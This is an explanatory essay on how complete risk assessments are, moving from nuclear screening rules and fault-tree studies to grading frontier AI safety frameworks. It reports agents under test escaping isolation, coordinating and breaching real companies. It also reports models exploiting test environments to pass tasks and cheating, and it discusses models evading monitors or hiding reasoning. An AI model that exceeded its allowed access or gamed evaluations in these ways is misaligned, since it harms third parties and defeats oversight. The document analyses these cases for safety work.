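Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of reactor accidents since the 1970s, and they have detailed rules for part of this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets plant operators support a request to change a plant with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), which covers such requests, divides omissions into known and unknown ones. Known omissions might include earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. Engineers may leave out a known source of risk because they expect it to add little, because they lack the resources to analyse it, or because no agreed method exists, as with ageing equipment and the way a plant organises its staff.

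An operator that finds a relevant omission can extend the model. It can also narrow the request until the missing part no longer matters, for instance by not changing any of the equipment that protects the plant during a shutdown. Or it can use *screening*, which means showing that the missing part contributes too little to affect the decision.

Engineers can screen out some hazards by argument alone, such as an avalanche at a plant in the middle of a desert. But the guidance restricts which arguments they may use. They have to check each mode of operation separately, because a hazard that is harmless at full power may cause harm during a shutdown. They can't dismiss a hazard because the plant is designed to withstand it, or because operators would probably recover in time. At an existing plant, they should also walk through the building to confirm that the layout is what they think it is.

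If an argument isn't enough, engineers can do a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. For fires in a room, they might assume that every fire destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers don't help. If the risk is still negligible, they can stop. Otherwise they make the assumptions less pessimistic step by step, or model the fires properly.

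Suppose three access keys for a retired version of the coding agent still work (all figures for the agent in this section are invented). The bounding assumption is that a thief obtains and uses all three within a year. Those three events would exceed the whole current estimate, so the analyst can't screen the keys out. The developer could remove this risk in ten minutes by cancelling the keys.

The guidance also limits what engineers can leave out in total. Each accident sequence they drop should contribute less than 1% of the estimated frequency of core damage from that hazard, and all the dropped sequences together less than 5%. Without the second limit, someone could split a serious risk into pieces small enough to ignore. For the agent's 1.8 events a year, the limits would be 0.018 for each dropped path and 0.09 for all dropped paths together. Six paths with upper bounds of 0.017 each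 would pass individually, but they add up to 0.102, so the analyst would have to put at least one back in the analysis.

None of this works for unknown omissions, because nobody can put an upper bound on a hazard they haven't thought of. Drouin and colleagues point to other methods for these, such as safety margins, but their steps for reviewing completeness deal almost entirely with scope and screening. They do consider how far a result is from the limit. NRC staff ask for less justification when a result is below the limit by a factor of about ten or more. With a tenfold margin, the risks the engineers missed would have to total more than nine times the risk they found before the plant exceeded the limit. The coding agent has no such margin, since 1.8 events a year is already above the developer's limit of one.

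Engineers also have to document the basis for each exclusion. At an NRC workshop on fires, earthquakes and other difficult parts of these assessments, experts sorted the sources of uncertainty by type, including completeness, and ranked the importance of each as high, medium or low. A similar ranking would make the agent's table of excluded risks more useful, because a manager could see which gap to close first.

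The rules for screening, like fault trees, should work better for the agent's network settings and access keys than for the model. This is because, as Jackson and colleagues note, classical methods assume that people can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail. Unknown omissions probably make up a larger share of the total for the model.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

An analyst's omission would matter less if readers of the assessment noticed it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice omissions, using the everyday problem of a car that won't start. They described the main experiment again in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

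Three groups of college students each received a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. The other two versions each left out three of the six. The students were told that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

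Students with the full diagram attributed 7.8 of the 100 delays to "other" and another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. One of the shortened diagrams left out only those three branches, so students who saw it should have put about 47 delays under "other". They put only about 16 there, and assigned about four fifths of the missing 39 to the branches they could still see.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. This is the more worrying result for risk assessment, because it suggests an incomplete list can make the whole system look safer. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

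In the 1978 experiments, people also gave a cause more weight when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. A register with twelve entries about hidden text on web pages and one about careless reviewers could therefore distort a manager's view of both, even if every entry is accurate.

A diagram of car trouble is very different from a risk assessment that took months. People may overlook causes missing from the diagram because they trust, perhaps reasonably, that whoever drew it included the main ones. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation (credibility) against two others: that the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), and that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity). If the causes don't come to mind, reviewers should write their own list before they see the official one. If reviewers trust the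 diagram too much, telling them how little time went into it would help.

The experiments are better evidence about reviewers than about the people who do the assessment. A senior manager who has one day to review and approve the coding agent's risk register is in much the same position as the students, so asking that manager whether anything is missing is a nearly useless check.

### Comparing whole assessments

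In the European project ASSURANCE, seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The teams differed widely on how often accidents would happen and how far the harm would reach. Those that used probabilities still broadly agreed on which scenarios mattered most. But ranking the scenarios by deterministic methods, which consider an accident's consequences without estimating its frequency, could lead to completely different conclusions.

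This affects completeness because teams use their rankings to decide which scenarios to study closely. One team may spend weeks on a scenario that another drops on the first day. We can't tell from the project how many hazards each team missed, because nobody had a correct list to compare their results with. The agreement among the probabilistic teams doesn't prove they were right either, since they may have learned the same habits.

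*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) came closer to counting omissions, in a study of a clinic that manages patients on blood-thinning drugs. A workshop using SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, identified 61 risks, and a workshop on the same day using a healthcare version of FMEA identified 72. Each method found fewer than half of the risks the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from staff interviews, management discussions and investigations of past incidents.

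The results come from a single clinic, and the counts don't measure how serious the missed risks were. Still, the workshops had experienced leaders and staff who knew the process, and either list would have looked thorough to someone who hadn't seen the other. Koessler and Schuett's advice that AI companies use several techniques in a given situation fits these results well.

### Fukushima

Sometimes people find an omission and still don't act on it. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, originally designed it for a tsunami of about 3 metres, based on a wave that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site to a height of roughly 15 metres and disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment at once, and three reactors melted down.

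The first design height illustrates a habit that Slovic and colleagues describe, citing research on people who lived on flood plains. Managers there seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses that should concern them. The generators resembled the coding agent's two controls in that one cause could defeat several layers of protection that looked separate on paper.

TEPCO had some warning that a wave this large was possible. In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers later used this conclusion in a trial calculation for the plant and got a wave of more than 15 metres. The company regarded the result as provisional and asked for further study of the method. The International Atomic Energy Agency (2015) reports in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that TEPCO took no interim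 protective measures while it waited for that study, and that the regulator didn't require prompt action.

In fairness to the company, experts disagreed about the panel's conclusion, and the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the trial calculation, so the calculation was nearly right about the height partly for the wrong reason. Doubt about the evidence was a reason to study it further, but the company could still have taken cheap precautions in the meantime, such as placing a spare generator on higher ground. Nobody had decided in advance what result would be alarming enough to require such precautions.

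### Estimating what two teams both missed

The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two teams search the coding agent for hazards without consulting each other. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 30 hazards are half of the total, and the total is 60:

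estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

So about ten hazards are on neither list.

The estimate assumes that both teams search the same system, with the same boundary, and that they work independently, so that one team is no more likely to find a hazard because the other found it. It also assumes that all hazards are about equally easy to find and that the analyst matches the two lists correctly. Matching is hard because one team may write "excessive permissions" where the other writes "agent can reach the billing system". If the analyst had recognised only 15 matches instead of 20, the estimated total would be 80.

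Even if every assumption holds, chance alone leaves a 95% range of roughly 50 to 70 hazards. The estimate is precise enough to tell whether the assessment has probably found most hazards or has barely started, but not to establish that exactly ten remain.

Similar training makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and two independent teams find 40 and 30 of them. About 12 would be on both lists. If both teams learned security from the same courses, they will tend to notice the same hazards, and the overlap might rise to 20. The formula then gives 60 hazards instead of 100, which makes the assessment look more complete than it is.

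The worst case is a group of hazards that neither team can see. For example, security engineers might be able to recognise 60 hazards, while another 60 would occur only to someone who has worked in a customer's billing department. Two teams of security engineers could find 40 and 30 of the first 60, with 20 in common, and estimate a total of 60. The true total would be 120, but the teams could not tell that from their lists.

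Teams with very different backgrounds can cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the second team consists of billing staff and finds only ten of the same hazards as the engineers, the formula gives 120, which may be too high. In the clinic study, the two workshops found about 100 risks between them and shared at most 30, which would imply a total of at least 146. Some of that gap may exist only because the two methods uncover different kinds of problem. For a safety check, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, and teams with different backgrounds are also more likely to find new hazards. An analyst should therefore choose teams that differ, and treat the resulting figure as a reason to search further.

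### Agents under test that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, and METR published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

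On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

In both cases the harm came from an activity that developers carry out to learn about risk. Published documents covered most of the contributing factors but did not name the combination, so whether they had identified the activity as a source of risk depends on how specific an entry must be. The Code of Practice lists inadequate infrastructure security, access to tools and the level of human oversight, all of which played some part, but it has no entry for the test environment itself. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework committed the company to measuring its tracked risks at each covered deployment, but an evaluation of an unreleased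 model usually comes before any deployment. The framework required safeguards during development only for models at its highest level of capability. The companies' internal registers may have covered more.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, do describe something close to it. They worked through a safety argument for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and concluded that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can lead to harm. Their paper appeared in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, so it isn't evidence that anyone saw the danger beforehand.

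People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, as Fischhoff showed in 1975. One way to reduce this bias is to use only documents from before the event and ask what an analyst could have written from them.

OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1 described a hacking exercise in which the intended target had failed to start. The model found a weakness in the surrounding test set-up and used it to get the answer. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol described a model that exploited bugs in test environments to pass tasks. The idea that development itself needs a risk assessment predates both reports. Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that companies working towards human-level AI should assess risks before training a model.

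With these documents, an analyst could reasonably have written "an agent under test reaches a system outside the test, because the isolation is faulty and doing so helps it score". A HAZOP team could have identified this scenario without them, by applying the guideword "other than" to the intent that the agent attacks only the test target. The general scenario was foreseeable, and leaving it out of a published list of risk sources was avoidable.

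However, none of those earlier documents described the specific case of hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising a joint attack, and an analyst who had predicted it would have had trouble defending a probability for it. OpenAI also could not have learned from Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic disclosed them more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If developers had reported such events to one another within days, the warning might have come in time.

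The assessment of the coding agent has the same gap. To show that the attempt rate is low enough, the developer would need about 5,400 clean runs in realistic workspaces. At the assumed rate of one out-of-scope attempt in 1,000 runs, the expected number of attempts during the trial is 5.4. Both controls fail in 15 of 1,000 attempts, so if the test workspaces can reach real systems, the trial itself has about an 8% chance of causing an event. The analyst should add the trial to the register and have someone confirm, before the first run, that the workspaces connect only to copies.

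### Working checks

The most direct check is to have an outside team identify risks without first seeing the existing register, for the same reason that an open session should come before a taxonomy. The developer should give the team the agent, its documentation and a customer's workspace, collect the team's list of risks, and only then compare it with the register. For the reasons above, a former billing manager and a hospital's IT administrator would be more useful than two additional security engineers.

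The analyst can also search backward, from a harm to its possible sources. Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which people start from a risk and repeatedly ask how it might occur. For example, suppose a stranger has the passwords of 200 customers. The agent works for one customer at a time, so a search that starts from the agent would probably miss this harm. Working backward, someone might realise that the developer's monitor stores every command it checks, including any password in the command. The register lists the monitor as a control, but it is also the one place from which a thief could steal everybody's passwords.

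Parts of the register with few entries are worth checking again. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area with few problems listed in their review may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe. They also note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If the agent's register has 45 entries on software faults and two on misuse, that is most likely because the team consists of software engineers.

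Many omissions begin as assumptions that somebody made for good reasons and then forgot. An assumption log lists each one, the part of the assessment that depends on it, and a signal that would reopen the question:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Signal that reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Test workspaces connect only to copies of real systems | The safety of the 5,400-run trial | Any connection to an address that isn't on the test's list |
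| Customers keep the approval step switched on | The number of flawed changes that get through | More than 2% of changes enter a main version with no recorded approval |
| Both controls fail together in 15 of 1,000 attempts | The estimate of 1.8 events a year | A workspace is active for an hour and the monitor receives nothing from it |
| The underlying model stays the same | The attempt rate and the results of all trial runs | A new model, new tools or further training |

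Each signal needs a named person who watches for it and a fixed response, such as halting the trial. TEPCO had a striking result from its own engineers but no rule for what to do about it. Agreeing on a threshold in advance also means that the person who raises the alarm doesn't have to argue during launch week that 2.3% is high enough to act on.

A log can only contain assumptions that people know they are making. Barrett and colleagues have the decision-maker write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. A manager at the developer might write, "I don't know why the agent sometimes reruns a test forty times." The analyst can then check whether that behaviour points to a hazard. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is too early to say how well the method works.

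The last check compares predictions with what happens. At 1.8 events a year, the developer should expect 0.9 in six months. If it records four, the estimate is probably too low, because the chance of four or more at the predicted rate is about 1.3%. Recording none is much less informative, because the chance of that is 41% even if the estimate is right.

Checking whether each event matches a scenario in the register is often more useful. Suppose two of the four events followed paths nobody had written down. Four events are too few for a precise figure, but they suggest that the register misses a substantial share of what goes wrong. This would matter even if the total number of events had matched the prediction. Near misses can be checked in the same way, and there are usually more of them.

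### Acting on the gaps that remain

No check can prove that a list of risks is complete. Two teams may miss the same risk, a search backward from harms covers only harms that somebody can imagine, and a comparison with real events finds some omissions only after people have been hurt. Extra checks lower the chance of missing something important, but nobody can measure well by how much.

When an analyst identifies a gap in the assessment, it usually suggests a particular precaution. If nobody knows how the agent behaves in hospitals, the developer can decline hospitals as customers. If nobody has measured how well reviewers catch flaws, the developer can keep the agent away from payment systems until someone has. The nuclear operator does the same when it narrows a request to what its model covers. A product manager might object that an incomplete assessment is pointless, or that "we may have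 missed something" could justify delaying any product forever. The objection has some force against vague appeals to the unknown, but less against gaps that the analyst has identified.

The two-team estimate can also help set a margin for missed hazards. Suppose the developer fixes the setup fault and brings the estimate down to 0.9 events a year, just under its limit of one. If the teams found 50 of about 60 hazards, and the missed ones contribute as much on average as those found, the real figure is nearer 0.9 × 60/50 = 1.08, over the limit. This adjustment is crude, because the hazards both teams missed may be rarer or worse than the rest, but it is better than assuming they contribute nothing.

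A cautious developer would aim well below one event a year and expand in stages. It could sell the agent to 50 more businesses, keep live systems disconnected, and compare events with the register for six months before offering the product more widely. If the assessment has missed something serious, fewer people will be exposed when it is discovered.

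## How frontier developers' frameworks and reports measure up

The analyst of the coding agent can open the developer's files, question its engineers and ask for more tests, but a customer, journalist or legislator usually has only what the developer publishes. This is mainly its frontier safety framework and its *system cards*, the reports released with new models that describe the developer's tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use these documents to judge how well a company has handled sources, outcomes, uncertainty and the reliability of its information, but they need to notice what kind of statement they are reading.

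### Promises, procedures and evidence

A company makes a *promise* when it commits to an activity or a result. A *described procedure* adds who will do what, when and by which method, in enough detail for a stranger to notice a skipped step. *Published evidence* covers what people did for a particular model and what they found. Suppose the coding agent's developer published these statements (all invented):

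| Demand | Promise | Described procedure | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | "We look for new risks before each release." | Two teams search separately, and the analyst records a reason for every exclusion | The teams found 50 hazards, 20 of them on both lists, and the excluded risks appear in an appendix |
| Outcomes | "We consider severe consequences." | Each scenario continues until a person or organisation suffers harm, and names the controls that must fail | A scenario in which 40,000 client records leak, with the range of possible losses |
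| Uncertainty | "We take uncertainty into account." | Every estimate has a range, and the developer delays wider sales if it expects more than one event a year | "We expect 1.8 events a year, but nobody has measured the attempt rate in customers' workspaces." |
| Reliability | "We rely on high-quality evidence." | Someone outside the product team grades each piece of evidence | The 300-run trial gets a grade of "very low", with the reasons |

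A company may promise a practice in its framework without showing that it follows through, or report a practice without promising to continue it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives an example of each. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but if a company's current framework doesn't mention such a practice, readers can't tell whether the company did it regularly or only once. A promise would give them some idea of whether to expect it again.

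Evidence that a company broke its own rules also belongs in the last column. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic was assessing itself, so readers may doubt that judgment, but they can do so only because it published the lapses.

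### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, graded the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Their 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and others proposed in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

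Each criterion has a checklist. For example, one checklist includes whether a company has defined, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. The researchers then gave each company one of seven scores for each criterion: 0% if its framework never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for progressively more complete approaches. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

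| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
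| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |

For identification, nine of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they left others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, score above 10% for justifying exclusions. Cohere, a Canadian developer with the lowest total score, is unusually open about why it excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI. It argues that studies of their likelihood are still methodologically immature, which is a reason readers can assess and dispute.

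Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) score highest on risk modelling because they publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a fully updated corporate network and carries out ransom or theft without human help, far more cheaply than criminals could buy the same service. Meta also identifies the ability to reliably solve hacking challenges at a professional level as one that would make the attack possible. No company publishes scores for the probability or severity of the scenarios it models.

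The frameworks do no better on analysis. None of the twelve expresses the risk a company will accept as a combination of probability and severity. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of that harm is unacceptable. The coding agent's limit of one event a year, published with the spread of losses per event, would do better on this point than any of the twelve.

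Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful. One of the few numerical thresholds is OpenAI's for AI self-improvement, which is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of the companies sets a clear numerical target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Nine hardly monitor changes in the outside world, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to draw out a model's abilities.

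The study also calculates a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall and 47% for identification, so companies could improve a lot by borrowing from one another. The study puts the ceiling for analysis at 28%, which must be too low. OpenAI alone scored 28%, and on one criterion, describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, it scored 10% while G42 scored 90%, so a company that combined their best practices would score higher than 28%. (The study's text also gives the top score for analysis as Meta's 30%, while its table has Meta at 27%.) The study's suggestion that the whole industry lacks robust approaches to analysis is therefore weaker than the 28% implies.

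Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to the total, so three such changes could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers also graded whether a framework covers a process, not the quality of that process. A company could score well for defining clear thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

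Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, so the median of 18% doesn't mean that companies do 18% of what safety requires. The scores are most useful for finding specific gaps, because the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each of their 780 judgments.

### New risks and the limits of knowledge

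In identifying risks, the companies fall furthest short on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% for committing to do this. None clearly commits to using red-teaming findings to update its risk models either.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also examines how companies look for unknown risks. Its risk-identification indicator covers known risks from the literature, open-ended red teaming and the variety of techniques a company uses. In its assessment of the 2025 frameworks, the institute recorded that Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests if they find any. SaferAI gave the same version of Meta's framework no more than 10% for finding new risks. The two organisations probably disagree about whether workshops count as an open-ended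 search, so readers may want to read the quotations before relying on either verdict.

In their 2025 comparison of five frameworks, Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks tended to leave out two of ISO 31000's factors, limits of knowledge and the reliability of information, even though the risks they cover may be highly uncertain. Several companies described their assessment as "holistic" without explaining what that involved. Frameworks that relied on several methods often left it unclear how the company would combine the results.

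This makes a framework hard to use when the evidence is poor. Suppose one test of the coding agent suggests that out-of-scope attempts are rare, while an outside expert thinks they are common. Unless the framework has a rule for this, such as using the more pessimistic estimate until someone resolves the dispute, managers can choose the more reassuring one.

Ziosi and colleagues also credit the frameworks with practices that general standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft first check quickly for early signs of a dangerous capability, then assess it in more depth if they find any. ISO/IEC Guide 51 has no such trigger. Some companies test models with extra tools, because customers will add tools too.

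### How independent the graders are

These three assessments share people and materials, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. Campos led the proposal behind SaferAI's criteria and is also one of the graders. The 2025 comparison has 23 authors, three of whom work at SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but appoints its own panel to grade. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the same mistake could appear in two assessments.

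SaferAI also has an interest in the result. It grades companies by how closely they follow its own proposed approach to managing risk. Its researchers have written several of the main papers on quantitative risk modelling for AI, a practice that earns points under its criteria. It also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and discloses this. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but a company that manages risk well in a different way could score badly. Each low score therefore raises the question of whether the missing practice would make anyone safer.

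The answer is fairly clearly yes for a definition of risk or a statement of uncertainty. The preference for firm commitments is more debatable because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, grading promises can encourage companies to make them for the sake of the grade.

### What has changed in 2026

The SaferAI study grades version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from May 2025. The first version, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

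Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which are supposed to quantify risk across all its deployed models. Anthropic had made three smaller revisions by 26 May. One authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

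According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, independently of its model releases. They must include threat modelling and explain how the company decided whether to continue developing and deploying its systems. The index also counts Anthropic among four leading companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but this is not a commitment, since any company can do that.

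In the table's terms, Anthropic gives up part of a promise in version 3 and adds a procedure for publishing evidence. The procedure helps readers judge how thoroughly Anthropic has assessed its risks, but the weaker promise makes it harder to predict what Anthropic would do after a bad result. SaferAI grades only the framework, not the resulting reports, so its scores would reflect the loss more fully than the gain.

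Some frameworks now cover more risks. In 2025 Anthropic left persuasion out of its framework because it thought the subject wasn't well enough understood. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework now includes harmful manipulation and cyber offence. An earlier assessment by the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind attributed its choice of risks to "early research" without describing a method. In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind starts with a wide range of risks and considers its models' capabilities, propensities and affordances. The EU's Code of Practice uses the same terms, so it may well have prompted the change.

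Companies now divide their commitments between several documents, so a reader who opens only one can misjudge what the commitments cover. Anthropic's compliance framework applies mainly to models that outsiders use, and the company is still developing the process for some internal uses. The framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" only for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. The index lists only the Preparedness Framework for OpenAI, although the company published its Frontier Governance Framework six days before the index stopped collecting evidence.

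The index's seven reviewers graded each company's safety framework as a whole and gave no separate grade for risk identification. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. None of the other four companies has published a framework, and none got higher than a D-. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores are not a certification of how safely any particular model performs.

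### Uncertainty in two recent reports

The rubric works best when applied to one claim at a time, because a system card can be careful about one risk and vague about another. Two recent documents, one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show how this affects the assessment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want) Anthropic had rated "very low". Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying alignment properties. This evidence is published, and a developer that reuses an earlier assessment is right to check for new properties. The comparison of overall capability is weaker support, because a model can be less capable on average but better at the task that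 matters, such as avoiding a monitor.

*Claude Opus 5*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", another Anthropic model. The rating shows the direction of the change but not its size, and "very low" has no figure attached. The post also disputes how Anthropic interpreted some experiments in which the model failed, including a costly 24-hour study in which it sat idle for eight hours. A competent user would have stepped in or tried again, so the failures may reflect weak elicitation more than a lack of ability.

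In its system card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic is more specific about what it doesn't know. It considers the model to be of limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, "with uncertainty about the extent" to which it might speed up the work of people who already have expertise. Because the stated uncertainty is about experts, an analyst would know to ask next for an experiment that measures how much the model speeds up their work.

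The best example of a company acting on doubtful evidence is Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, rather than relying on those assessments alone. Under the rubric, this is evidence on both uncertainty and reliability.

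On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Announcing that a model might have crossed a threshold, without waiting for proof, is the cautious way to handle uncertainty about a severe risk.

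By 3 September, OpenAI no longer had this doubt. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI based this conclusion on automated benchmarks and expert judgment. The conclusion deserves some trust because it goes against OpenAI's own interest, although the company may gain a reputation for having the most powerful model. But the threshold describes a capability, so a hospital or a bank can't tell from Astra crossing it how likely an attack is or how much damage one would do.

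OpenAI's reassuring claims need more careful reading. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company has found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the tests were to detect hidden reasoning if it existed. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem, since it called for auditing methods that don't rely only on reading a model's chain of thought. It also noted that its findings about monitoring came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitors, which helps readers avoid mistaking them for rates in everyday use.

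OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a weak baseline because it has a record of cheating in METR's tests. Astra could be a clear improvement and still violate restrictions too often for some uses.

Reports can also change after publication, so it matters which version a reader uses. OpenAI (2026) revised the full system card on 22 September to add results from updated alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An always-on agent has different affordances from one that handles a single request, so a customer who relied on the original card would have missed information about a new source of risk.

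### How much developers should have to publish

Developers can object that their public frameworks are summaries, so outsiders who grade them are judging the documents rather than the full risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with excellent internal records and a short framework would score badly. Companies also can't safely publish everything. A realistic scenario for a biological attack could help someone carry one out, and a detailed account of how the coding agent's monitor works would help an intruder avoid it.

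Critics reply that the public needs to see something to hold companies accountable, and that much of the missing material would be harmless to publish. An attacker learns nothing useful from how a company defines risk, why it excluded a subject, or its admission that only one small trial supports a conclusion. The frameworks provide some evidence for this. xAI names five steps in developing biological and chemical weapons for which it restricts help, without publishing instructions for any of them. G42 describes how secure its models must be against theft, which OpenAI declines to do for its own models.

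If publishing details would be dangerous, a company can show them to an independent auditor and publish the auditor's conclusions. Secrecy is therefore a convincing reason to withhold details of attacks and defences, but not to leave out uncertainty.

Developers can also argue that the standards were not written for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues agree, and add that the standards change too slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Requiring companies to follow an old standard closely could have kept them from developing their quick checks for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a voluntary framework and a "living document", which suits a field where the tests keep changing.

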